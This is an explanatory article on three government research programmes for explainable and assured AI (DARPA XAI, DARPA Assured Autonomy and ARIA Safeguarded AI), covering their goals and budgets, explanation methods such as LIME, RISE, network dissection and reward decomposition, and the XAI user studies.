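# Government programmes for explainable and assured AI: DARPA XAI, DARPA Assured Autonomy and ARIA Safeguarded AI

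## The three programmes and the gap they were meant to close

Explainable AI (XAI), Assured Autonomy and Safeguarded AI are research programmes on artificial intelligence whose behaviour people can understand or prove safe. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the US Department of Defense that funds high-risk technology, ran XAI from 2017 to 2021 and announced Assured Autonomy in August 2017. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has run Safeguarded AI since 2024 and plans to end it in late 2027.

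All three programmes respond to the way machine learning works, particularly deep learning. Engineers write the rules of a conventional program themselves. To build a neural network, they choose a structure with many adjustable numbers, and an algorithm changes those numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network often outperforms any rules people could write by hand, but people can't read its numbers as reasons, and a good test score is weak evidence of how it will behave on inputs unlike those in the test. XAI dealt mainly with the lack of readable reasons, while Assured Autonomy and Safeguarded AI dealt mainly with the lack of guarantees about behaviour.

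### The analyst's problem

DARPA's recurring example for XAI was an intelligence analyst. According to DARPA's call for proposals, quoted in Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016), an analyst who receives recommendations from algorithms "needs to understand why the algorithm has recommended certain activity". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing by the programme's manager for would-be applicants, développs the example more fully. The analyst is searching a mass of video, images and other records, and a trained classifier picks out a clip of two trucks involved in loading. The analyst must then decide whether to report the clip, pursue it or dismiss it as a false alarm.

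A label and a confidence score are a poor basis for that decision. The score could be the same whether the classifier responded to the trucks and the crates passing between them or to the concrete yard where most of its training examples took place. A recommendation based on the trucks and crates has some value in a new place, but one based on the yard has very little value anywhere else.

Gunning listed the questions such a user would want to ask the system: why it chose this and not something else, when it succeeds and fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Some of these concern a single decision, but others concern the system's behaviour over many cases, including future ones, and a good answer about one clip may not help with those. Answers about behaviour over many cases matter even more in the briefing's other example, an operator who sends autonomous vehicles on simulated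 missions, because the operator reads an account of the last mission to decide which tasks to delegate next.

### Explanations and proofs

The analyst's classifier is a *black-box model*, meaning that people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot readily follow the computation in between. The military electronics association AFCEA described the user's side of it as a request going in and an answer coming back. A model can be a black box even when nothing about it is secret, because an engineer can print out every number in a neural network and still be unable to follow what it does.

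An *inherently interpretable model* is one whose own computation a person can read. A short list of if-then rules qualifies. So does an additive model, whose output is a sum of separate terms,

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where b is a constant and each function f depends on one input only. Anyone can plot the functions one by one and see exactly how much each input added to the score. The explanation and the model are the same object, so they cannot disagree.

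A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a black-box model's output that a separate method produces after training. For example, a *saliency map* is a picture that marks which parts of an input most affected the output; for the analyst, it might shade the trucks or the concrete. Another approach is to fit a simple model to the black box's inputs and outputs and interpret the simple model instead. Because a separate method produces the explanation, it may not match what the black box computed. A simple model that agrees with the classifier on 95 of 100 clips misdescribes it on the other five, which may be the important ones.

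DARPA funded both approaches from the start. *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists among DARPA's plans for 2018 one prototype built from "inherently more interpretable" techniques, one built from neural networks modified to be easier to interpret, and one that would create an explainable model for an existing black box. Under these plans, the programme could meet its commitments without replacing any black-box models.

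*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system meets its *specification* for every input or state that a stated model covers. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. For a network that steers an aircraft along a runway, it might be that the aircraft stays on the tarmac from any starting point within two metres of the centre line. A proof would cover all of the infinitely many such starting points, whereas tests cover only the ones somebody tried.

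However, the proof holds only for the equations that model the aircraft, its camera and the ground. Safeguarded AI calls such a mathematical description of a system's surroundings a *world model*. If real tyres slip in a way the equations leave out, the aircraft may still roll onto the grass, even though the theorem remains true. A proof also doesn't explain the network's behaviour, so an engineer could have a valid proof about the steering network without knowing how it determines an angle.

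*Assurance* is the broader work of justifying confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers usually present it as an *assurance case*, a structured argument that may rest on proofs, tests, simulations and limits on how people operate the system. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* had the harder aim of "continual assurance", which starts with a provisional case at design time that engineers and software then monitor, update and re-evaluate as the system and its environment change. This requires a *runtime monitor*, software that checks a system while it operates and can trigger a safe fallback. All this is necessary because some parts of the system, which DARPA calls *learning-enabled components*, get their behaviour from data. One example is the network that steers the aircraft.

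### How DARPA and ARIA run a programme

Both agencies give one person wide discretion over a programme and pay outside teams to do the research. DARPA calls that person a programme manager and ARIA a programme director. Some programmes are expected to fail under this system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2020) describes a culture of risk-taking and tolerance for failure at DARPA, which was founded in 1958. The system also ties each programme closely to the person who runs it. David Dalrymple, the first director of Safeguarded AI, had spent five years working out how mathematics might guarantee trustworthy AI, according to ARIA's public programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, later took over as director.

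Gunning, Vorm and colleagues recall in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* that DARPA formulated the programme in 2015. The agency's Information Innovation Office issued a public call, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, on 10 August 2016, and Gunning briefed potential bidders the next day. Bidders had to propose a learning method, an interface for presenting explanations, a test problem of their own and a way of measuring success.

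Each programme consists of *technical areas* (TAs), numbered parts with their own teams and budgets. Gunning expected XAI's first area to have eight to twelve teams, each with a machine-learning group, a human-computer interaction group and funding of roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. The second area was for a single team, probably from universities, that would summarise psychological theories of explanation and turn them into a computational model. A separate evaluator would design common tests and test existing machine-learning methods on them as a baseline.

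XAI was also divided into two phases. In the first, up to late 2018, teams were to demonstrate their systems on problems they had picked themselves. In the second, up to spring 2021, they were to work on common problems that the evaluator had set. This order makes sense for exploratory research, but it makes first-phase results hard to compare across teams.

The break between phases is also a convenient place to stop work. ARIA did so when it dropped a planned second-phase funding call on applications in cyber-physical systems (machinery under software control, such as an electricity grid) and let the existing first-phase projects run to their scheduled end. That call belonged to TA3 in the programme's original numbering. Since May 2026 Safeguarded AI has had two areas, TA1 for tools and TA2 for applications, so "TA2" means something else in older documents. A director who can cancel and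 redirect work can respond quickly to events, but this also makes the programme harder to judge, because its final goals may differ from those the agency first funded.

### Goals, dates and money

DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists two goals for XAI. The first was to produce more explainable models while keeping prediction accuracy high. The second was to enable people to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Because the trust has to be appropriate, an explanation that persuades an analyst to accept every recommendation, including false alarms, fails the second goal even though it raises trust.

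DARPA's 2018 budget exhibit called Assured Autonomy "an outgrowth" of XAI, but XAI was meant for people who receive a system's decisions, while Assured Autonomy was for people who design vehicles and must show that those vehicles are safe. At the launch, DARPA (2017) explained why road and flight testing would not be enough. Serious accidents are rare, so judging a driverless vehicle only by comparing its accident rate with that of human drivers could take millions of physical trials over decades. Simulation reduces the number of trials but offers little confidence about improbable, catastrophic events. Existing safety standards also assumed that a system stops learning once it is in service. The programme's manager, Sandeep Neema, wanted evidence that a system met explicit safety goals, and he wanted that evidence to change as the system did. Inside Defense reported that Boeing and Northrop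 Grumman were to supply testbeds.

ARIA now bases Safeguarded AI on the observation that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) write software much faster than human engineers, but methods for checking that software have not kept up. ARIA is funding an open-source toolkit that fleets of these agents would use to produce formally verified code, control systems and models. The two DARPA programmes aimed to explain AI or prove it safe, while Safeguarded AI also uses AI to do much of the proving.

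The total cost of the DARPA programmes is hard to establish because the agency's annual budget exhibits give yearly figures but no programme totals. They show $11.1 million for XAI in fiscal year 2017 (US fiscal years begin in October of the previous calendar year). DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) lists a further $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019 and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. For Assured Autonomy, it lists $15.7 million for 2018, $17.5 million for 2019 and a request for $25.6 million for 2020. Including the requests, these figures add up to about $73.4 million for XAI and $58.8 million for Assured Autonomy.

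Both sums come from a single budget line and include a year that was only a request, so neither is a final cost. Requests can also change, as when DARPA asked for $22 million for XAI in fiscal 2019, about $3 million more than the figure it listed a year later. XAI continued into 2021, so its full cost was probably higher. The amounts for 2017 to 2019 fit Gunning's plan, since eight to twelve teams at the stated rates would cost between $6.4 million and $24 million a year. The request for 2020 was about $2 million above that range. ARIA states a budget of £59 million, though it changed its plans for spending the money during the programme.

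| | Explainable AI (XAI) | Assured Autonomy | Safeguarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | DARPA, United States | DARPA, United States | ARIA, United Kingdom |
| Dates | 2017 to 2021 | Announced August 2017; end date not found | 2024 to late 2027 (planned) |
| Budget | About $73.4m for fiscal 2017–2020, including a $26.1m request; full total not found | About $58.8m for fiscal 2018–2020, including a $25.6m request; full total not found | £59m |
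| Stated goal | More explainable models with high accuracy; users who understand and appropriately trust them | Continual assurance of machines with learning-enabled components | Quantitative guarantees for AI-produced code, control systems and models (as restated in May 2026) |
| Intended user | Analysts and operators who depend on a system's output | Designers of autonomous vehicles and similar machines, military and commercial | Builders of critical software, hardware and infrastructure |
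| Promised deliverable | A library of machine-learning and interface software | Public tools that fit into engineers' design software | An open-source toolkit for verification by AI agents, with demonstrations |

### Three gaps with deep learning

The gap between deep learning and AI that humans can understand or verify can mean any of three things. Each needs to be measured differently, and progress on one does not necessarily bring progress on the others.

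The *performance gap* is the difference in performance between the best interpretable or verifiable model and the best black-box model on the same task. If the best black box sorted 92% of clips correctly and the best rule list sorted 85%, the gap would be seven percentage points. Post-hoc explanation of the black box changes neither score, so only a better interpretable or verifiable model can narrow the gap. XAI's first goal targeted this gap, which DARPA assumed was real. Gunning illustrated it for bidders with a chart of accuracy against explainability, with the explainability scale marked "notional".

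The *understanding gap* is the difference between what users believe a model will do and what it does. XAI's second goal targeted this gap. An evaluator can measure it by asking people to predict the model's output on new cases and counting their mistakes. Gunning included such predictions in the evaluation plan, alongside users' ratings of an explanation's clarity and usefulness, their task performance and whether their trust was appropriate. Keeping these measures separate was wise, because a user can be very pleased with an explanation without predicting the model any better. Post-hoc explanations can narrow the gap when they are faithful to the model, but plausible explanations that are wrong can widen it.

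The *assurance gap* is the difference between the largest systems for which anyone can prove a guarantee and the systems in use. The gap can widen even as verification tools improve, as it would if they came to handle networks ten times larger while the networks in use grew a hundredfold. Size alone doesn't measure the gap, because a proof about a large network may concern a trivial property or an unrealistically tidy environment.

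Assured Autonomy addressed this third gap for vehicles with learned components. DARPA's plans for 2020 called for "scalable methods" of formal verification and for monitors to detect when operating conditions had drifted from the training data. Safeguarded AI also addresses the gap, but its focus has changed. ARIA first set out to provide guarantees for AI systems operating in the physical world, and its current plan concentrates on software and hardware that AI agents help to produce. A proof that code is correct holds whether or not anyone understands the network that wrote it, so success would narrow the assurance gap for code but not for the networks themselves.

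## How DARPA's XAI teams made models explain themselves

DARPA saw three ways to make machine learning more explainable. In their 2019 progress report, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha call them deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction. Deep explanation keeps the neural network but changes its design or training so that parts of it correspond to things people recognise, or adds a component that generates explanations. Interpretable models have a readable structure, such as a list of rules or a diagram of causes. Model induction runs experiments on the original model without changing it, then infers a simpler, approximate model from the results.

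Eleven teams began building explainable systems in May 2017. Five worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomous systems, and three on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), by team members Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, reviewed the literature on what makes an explanation good. The team was unable to build the computational model DARPA wanted, but its descriptive models helped the evaluator decide what to measure.

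DARPA had meant to support several approaches, but deep learning soon dominated the field. Gunning calls deep learning "sort of the only game in town" in TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), which reports that tools for interpreting neural networks would be the programme's main focus.

### Explaining a model from its inputs and outputs

The pattern for model induction was LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, before the programme began. LIME explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, runs the black-box model on each copy and fits a simple linear model to the results. If f is the black box and g the simple model, LIME looks for the g that minimises

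Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z)]²,

where z runs over the altered copies and the weight π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original. A penalty on complexity keeps g short enough to read.

With images, LIME cuts the picture into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and hides some of them in each copy. For the analyst's clip of two trucks, it might return

g = 0.1 + 0.1 × (trucks visible) + 0.1 × (crates visible) + 0.6 × (yard visible).

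The analyst would learn that the concrete yard accounts for most of the score and could discount the recommendation.

LIME takes an input and a black-box model and returns a short list of weights. A sum of separate weights can't represent a rule such as "trucks count only if crates are also visible". In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) accept that the approximation is fairly good close to the input, but warn that a linear model may not faithfully represent a sufficiently complex network. They also found that LIME's reliance on patches made its maps less accurate.

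Their own method, RISE, dispenses with both the patches and the linear model. The acknowledgements credit DARPA's XAI programme with part of the funding, and Saenko belonged to the team led by the University of California, Berkeley. RISE covers parts of an image at random, records the model's score for each covered version and gives every pixel the average score of the versions in which it stayed visible. For pixel p of image I, the importance is

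S(p) ≈ [1 / (N · E[M])] · Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(p).

Here Mᵢ is one of N random masks, equal to 1 where it keeps a pixel and 0 where it hides one. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the image and mask pixel by pixel, f is the model's score for the class in question, and E[M] is the average share of masks that keep a given pixel.

Suppose an image has four regions and each of six masks keeps two of them. The model's score is 0.9 whenever region 1 is visible and 0.1 otherwise.

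| Regions visible | Model's score |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.1 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.1 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.1 |

Region 1 is visible in the top three rows, so its importance is 0.9. Region 2 is visible in one row with a score of 0.9 and two rows with a score of 0.1, so its importance is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.37. Regions 3 and 4 get the same value as region 2. The formula gives the same result for region 1. The sum is 2.7, N is 6 and E[M] is one half, so the importance is 2.7 / (6 × 0.5) = 0.9.

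Regions 2, 3 and 4 have no influence on this model, yet their importance isn't zero, because each of them shares a mask with region 1. If the model instead scores 0.9 only when regions 1 and 2 are both visible, those two regions each get 0.37, the same value the irrelevant regions got before, while regions 3 and 4 get 0.1. A value is therefore meaningful only relative to others in the same map, and the map doesn't show that the model needs both regions together. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which describes RISE and other methods that hide parts of an input in a common framework, likewise defines RISE's output as the mean prediction when a pixel is included.

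On real images, hiding pixels one by one would create an enormous number of possible masks, and slight changes to scattered pixels can swing a network's score. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore drew masks on a coarse 7 by 7 grid, kept each cell with probability one half, enlarged the grid smoothly to the image's 224 by 224 pixels and shifted it at random. They used 4,000 masks per image for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50, running the network once per mask to explain each prediction.

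The maps could show which part of an image led a model to make a mistake. ResNet50 had detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the map showed that the error came from the one black sheep. The model had also detected a person in a photograph of two birds, mostly because of the bird on the left.

To test the maps without relying on human opinion, Petsiuk and colleagues removed pixels in the order of importance the maps gave them and measured how fast the model's score fell. A lower result on this deletion test is better, because the score should fall quickly when the pixels that caused the decision are removed. With ResNet50, RISE's result was 0.108, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's internal signals. RISE also did best on a test that added pixels back. Another test measured how often the map's brightest point fell inside the object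 that people had outlined. RISE was clearly ahead on this test with VGG16 but slightly behind the best method with ResNet50.

The deletion test and RISE share a weakness, because both depend on how the network responds to damaged pictures unlike those it was trained on. The paper concedes that adding an oval region to a plain background might make a classifier report a balloon. Some of its maps also have visible background noise, because RISE samples only a few thousand masks. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for object detectors, nevertheless credits RISE with noise-free maps that are more consistent with human explanations. Neither property would make a map faithful. If a network recognises cars by the road beneath them, a faithful map should highlight the road, even though people will probably think it wrong.

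Three other teams, including those at Texas A&M and Rutgers, also explained existing models. Texas A&M made predictions with a deep network and trained a shallow model to imitate and explain it. Rutgers used "Bayesian teaching", which selects the few examples from a data set that would best lead a person to the model's conclusion. To explain why a classifier labelled a face angry, the system would show similar and dissimilar faces from the training data, though users still had to work out which similarity mattered.

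Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, built software that searched a network's internal signals for traces of concepts that people had named, then removed and restored those concepts and recorded how the output changed. The software used the results to build a causal model, which it presented as a narrative. The team applied the method to a pedestrian detector and to an agent playing the Atari game Amidar. Interventions are better evidence of cause than correlations are. However, the causal model can include only the concepts people named, so if the detector responds to shadows and nobody named them, the narrative will leave them out.

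### The weight-randomisation test

A saliency map can look convincing whatever the network has learned, because a method that mainly traces edges will pick out the outlines of objects in most pictures. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested for this problem. They computed maps for a trained image classifier, replaced its learned weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output, and computed the maps again. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects this learning should change.

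Guided backpropagation traces the output back to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way. Its maps looked much the same after the model's upper layers were randomised, as did those from guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by that of guided backpropagation. Plain Grad-CAM passed the test, and so did simple gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. The result was directly relevant to XAI because the team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN planned to use Grad-CAM and included several of the method's inventors.

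RISE does not use the network's internal signals, and its formula offers some protection against producing maps that don't depend on the network. If a randomised network gave every masked image about the same score, every pixel would get about the same importance and the map would be blank. This would show only that the map depends on the network. The map could still rank the image regions wrongly, as can happen with LIME's patches.

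Later researchers questioned how much even failing the test proves. Yona and Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the tasks in the original experiments had confounded the results, and they built simple tasks on which some of the conclusions looked like artefacts. In 2023 Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative, noisy maps can do well on the test, and that randomising a network from the output downwards preserves much of the activity in its earlier layers, so even a faithful map should change only partly. Hedström and colleagues proposed fixes in 2024, including averaging out noise before comparing the maps. The original warning about guided backpropagation still seems sound insofar as nobody should accept its maps on looks alone, but the test is a poor way to rank methods that pass it.

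*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), a study at Oregon State University, cites the test among several comparisons of saliency methods and finds no consensus on which method is best. The study explained an agent in a purpose-built strategy game and made its saliency maps by changing whole objects, for example by turning a friend into an enemy or a large fort into a small one. These edits mostly produce situations that could occur in the game, which avoids part of the problem with blacked-out photographs. But they require access to the game's own description of its objects, and a camera image has no such description.

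### Finding concepts inside a neural network

Deep-explanation teams tried to get more information about a decision from the network itself. One approach trained a second network to write reasons in English. Gunning's update of November 2017 shows a system that identifies a downy woodpecker and generates an explanation that mentions its black and white plumage and the red spot on its crown. A network trained on explanations written by people learns to describe a woodpecker as people would, but the classifier may have used different features. Petsiuk and colleagues call such systems "third-person" models and criticise their low fidelity.

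*Network dissection* avoids this by examining the classifier's own units, the small detectors that make up each layer. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) matched single units to human concepts by measuring how well the image areas that activate a unit overlap with areas people labelled. The method needs a trained image network and a large set of labelled pictures. The team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built such a set, called Broden, with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them drawn pixel by pixel.

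The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run every picture through the network and record where, and how strongly, each unit responds.
2. For each unit, find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of its responses exceed.
3. Enlarge the unit's response to the size of the picture and mark the area above the threshold.
4. Compare that area with the labelled area for each concept across the whole data set.

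The score for unit k and concept c is the overlap divided by the combined area:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ ∩ L꜀| / Σ |Mₖ ∪ L꜀|,

where Mₖ is the area the unit marks and L꜀ is the area that people labelled. If a unit marks 100 pixels, people labelled 100 pixels as lamp and 20 pixels are common to both, the score is 20 / 180, or 0.11. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector when its best score exceeded 0.04, and they gave it the label of the concept with that score.

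That threshold is lenient, because when the two areas are equal in size, an overlap of about 8% of each is enough. The team reports that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the scores are better suited to comparing networks than to certifying what any one unit does. Raters also checked the labels for an older network, AlexNet, considering only units that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37%, compared with 82%.

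Bau and colleagues mixed the outputs of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer using a random rotation, which the next layer can exactly undo. The rotated network classified images just as well, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. A network's units can therefore become less readable without any loss of accuracy.

In these tests, accuracy and explainability often rose together, although DARPA had assumed a trade-off between them. Deeper networks had more concept detectors, with ResNet ahead of VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet in that order. Tripling the number of units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and simplifying its output stage produced many more detectors and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Batch normalisation, a common training aid, raised accuracy slightly but sharply reduced the number of detectors. Counting detectors measures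 only whether individual units can be named, so a person could name every unit in a layer without knowing how the network combines them.

Dissection also misses any concept that the labelled pictures lack. When several concepts fit a unit, the label can be odd. People called one AlexNet unit a window detector, but the algorithm matched it to a chequered texture. A label doesn't show that the unit affects the model's decision, because the method measures only what activates the unit.

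Network dissection was invented without DARPA funding. The acknowledgements of the April 2017 paper list other funders, and XAI research began only that May, but the extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), credits an XAI contract. MIT was on the Raytheon BBN team, which wanted to turn labelled units into sentences such as "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". The team also planned an audit trail of the most strongly activated path through the network. In *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium*, a retrospective on the project, Batra, Ferguson and colleagues report only limited benefits from showing people fixed explanations beside the system's answers. They then let users edit an explanation and had the system change its behaviour to match.

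### Splitting up an agent's reward

DARPA wanted explanations of autonomous systems as well as image models. The operator of an autonomous vehicle needs to know why it chose one action over another, and highlighting pixels rarely explains that.

Many such systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The agent estimates a value Q(s, a), the total future reward it expects if it takes action a in situation s, with distant rewards counting for less. It then picks the action with the highest value. A single number per action doesn't show why the agent prefers one action to another. If a racing agent swerves, an observer can't tell from the value whether it was heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle.

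Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, tackled this by keeping separate accounts. Their co-author Alan Fern led Oregon State's XAI team. Before training, a designer divides the reward into meaningful types, such as fuel, crashes and safe landings. The agent learns a value for each type, and the values add up to the usual total:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q꜀(s, a), summed over the reward types c.

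The interface explains why the agent prefers one action to another by subtracting their values for each type of reward and showing the differences as bars. Suppose a simulated moon lander fires its main engine instead of doing nothing. The differences might be +20 for avoiding a crash, +8 for lower speed, −10 for fuel and −5 for distance from the landing pad. They total +13, so the agent fires the engine.

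Such a chart is hard to read with a dozen reward types, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also defined a *minimal sufficient explanation*, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The disadvantages of firing the lander's engine add up to 15, and avoiding a crash is worth 20, so that advantage is a sufficient explanation by itself. The interface also lists the fewest disadvantages needed to show why each advantage in the explanation is necessary, in this case the fuel cost.

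Unlike a saliency map, these bars show the numbers that the agent adds up to make its choice. They can still mislead if the agent learned the numbers badly. An earlier training method, HRA, taught the agent to estimate each value as though it would afterwards pursue only that type of reward. In a small grid world, an agent trained this way stopped directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until the game ended. Walking into the wall left both the gold and the treasure available, and the agent valued each as though it would go on to collect it. The sum was therefore higher than the value of taking the treasure, which would have ended the game.

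Juozapaitis and colleagues fixed this by updating every value as if the agent would next take the action with the best total. They proved that the values then converge to the correct ones when the agent stores a separate entry for each combination of situation and action. The proof doesn't cover the neural-network version, but that version's values came very close to the true ones in the grid world.

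The method's main limitation is that someone must choose the reward types before training. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that such explanations need further steps before people can act on them. The explanations also leave out perception. The bars may show that the model predicts the lander will crash, but not which reading led to that prediction. The Oregon State strategy-game study dealt with this by giving each of six reward types its own network and saliency maps.

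Other researchers have kept developing the idea. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, combined the bars with a summary of the agent's behaviour at decisive moments. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the approach to actor-critic algorithms, a broad class of training methods, as an aid for designers. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies ten works that explain an agent through its expected rewards, usually by decomposing them.

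### Models with a readable structure

The University of Texas at Dallas led the team that departed furthest from deep learning. The team worked on *tractable probabilistic models*, which represent how likely different combinations of facts are and can answer certain questions about them exactly and quickly. In one type, the cutset network, a decision tree splits the cases by a few important facts, and each branch ends in a simple probability diagram relating the remaining facts.

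Take a model of cooking videos, one of the team's test problems. Suppose a knife is visible in 30% of clips. The cook is slicing in 80% of the clips with a knife and in 10% of those without one. The overall probability of slicing is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

The same model also works in reverse. If the cook is slicing, the probability that a knife is visible is 0.24 / 0.31, or about 77%. A user can ask for the most probable explanation for an observation, inspect the probabilities behind it and correct any that are wrong.

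The model takes a table of facts and produces probabilities that anyone can trace. Getting those facts from a video is difficult because the system must first recognise objects such as a knife from pixels. The Dallas team planned to combine its models with neural networks, but in such a system only the steps after recognition are readable. If the neural network mistakes a spoon for a knife, the probabilistic model will clearly explain a wrong conclusion. "Tractable" means that a computer can calculate answers from the model efficiently. A probabilistic model with thousands of branches can produce answers quickly and still be too large for anyone to read.

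The team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) represented scenes as and-or graphs so that a user could trace a conclusion back through the parts of a scene. These diagrams break a scene into required parts and alternative versions of them. Neural-network features supplied the evidence at the bottom of each graph.

### What the eleven teams produced

The table groups the teams by the main explainable model each one built and names each team after its lead institution. It draws on the team descriptions in Gunning and Aha and, for later work, on XAITK's *Capabilities by Tag*, the catalogue of the programme's public toolkit. "Built into training" means the system is still a neural network but was trained with a structure or signal meant to make it explainable.

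| Team | Main output | Category |
|---|---|---|
| UT Dallas | Tractable probabilistic models | Inherently interpretable |
| UCLA | And-or graphs of scenes and tasks | Inherently interpretable |
| UC Berkeley | Networks made of modules for subtasks; driving models that give reasons | Built into training |
| Oregon State | Reward decomposition for game-playing agents | Built into training |
| SRI International | Question-answering networks with attention maps, which show how the network weighted parts of an image | Built into training |
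| Charles River Analytics | Causal models of trained networks | Post-hoc |
| PARC | Cognitive models that match a drone controller's learned behaviour | Post-hoc |
| Carnegie Mellon | Descriptions of agents from behaviour logs; tracing of influential training data | Post-hoc |
| Raytheon BBN | Labelled units, saliency maps and sentences | Post-hoc |
| Texas A&M | Shallow models that imitate deep ones | Post-hoc |
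| Rutgers | Selection of explanatory examples | Post-hoc |

Six of the eleven teams mainly produced post-hoc explanations, which aim to help people understand a model without making the model itself interpretable. Three built explanation into training, and two built inherently interpretable models.

Several of these placements are debatable. Berkeley's team also produced RISE and trained extra networks to justify decisions, so it could count as post-hoc. Oregon State planned to train a separate explanation network for each decision network, which is also a post-hoc method. SRI's attention maps come from the model itself, but a high weight on one part of an image doesn't prove that the part determined the answer. Moving all three would raise the post-hoc count to nine. Two other teams could arguably leave the post-hoc group, since Carnegie Mellon also worked on agents that would be explainable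 from the start, and Raytheon BBN's editable explanations eventually became part of its system's operation. UCLA's placement depends on ignoring the neural networks beneath its graphs. Only the Dallas team had an inherently interpretable model as its central product, and it still needed a neural network to handle video.

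## What the XAI user studies found about explanations

DARPA wanted to know whether the eleven teams' explanations helped users, so the programme relied on experiments in which people performed tasks with the systems. Measuring a model's explainability automatically would have been convenient, as Gunning and Aha remark, but it would not have been enough, because an explanation can be faithful to the model and still be useless to the person reading it.

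### From explanation to trust

The programme's psychology team supplied the framework for these experiments. In its account, a user receives a recommendation with an explanation. The explanation changes the user's *mental model*, their idea of how the system works. A better mental model should help the user perform the task, and with experience the user should come to rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The team assigned a measurement to each step.

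| Step | Measurement | Example for the analyst searching video |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Quality against criteria set in advance; users' ratings of completeness, usefulness and accuracy | The analyst rates a shaded picture of the trucks as clear |
| Mental model | Understanding of the system; ability to predict its decisions in new situations | The analyst predicts which new clips the classifier will flag |
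| Task performance | Success at the job the system is meant to support | The analyst reports more real loading activity and fewer false alarms |
| Appropriate trust | Knowing when to accept a recommendation and when to reject it | The analyst accepts good recommendations and rejects those based on the concrete yard |

Improvement at one step may not lead to improvement at the next. For example, an analyst may predict the classifier well but make no better decisions, because the classifier's errors were already obvious. Of the four measurements, the test of the mental model is most directly relevant to the understanding gap.

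The evaluation plan had four experimental conditions:

- **No explanation.** People use the explainable system with its explanations switched off.
- **Full explanation.** The system explains every recommendation, decision or action.
- **Partial explanation.** The system leaves out some of the explanation, so that researchers can see which parts matter.
- **Control.** People use a state-of-the-art system that can't explain itself.

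The control is important because a team may have given up accuracy to make its model explainable. Suppose analysts using the explainable system judge 80 of 100 clips correctly without explanations and 84 with them. The explanations helped, but if analysts judge 88 correctly with a more accurate black box, they would be better off using that. Comparing only the first two conditions would not reveal this.

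### 12,700 participants and no common test

The programme ran three major evaluations, one in its first phase and two in its second. A 2021 retrospective by the programme's managers and evaluator counts about 12,700 participants across the user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 or so worked through it alone, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. This was a large effort for a field that seldom tests its methods on people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that only about 20% of projects evaluating explanations involve human subjects. However, online workers are a low-cost substitute for the analysts and drone operators DARPA had in mind, and they have less reason to care whether the system is right.

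For the final year, Eric Vorm's team at the US Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's evaluator, developed an *explanation scoring system*. It gave numerical scores to a user study's design, covering its task, domain, explanations, interface, choice of users, hypothesis, data collection and analysis. This was a useful check because a badly designed study can make almost any explanation look good. But a team could score highly for a sound experiment in which the explanations made no difference.

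DARPA dropped two parts of its original plan, including the psychology team's computational model of explanation, which the managers called "a bridge too far". A working model might have predicted which explanations would help which users. Without one, researchers had to run a separate experiment for each new combination of method, task and user.

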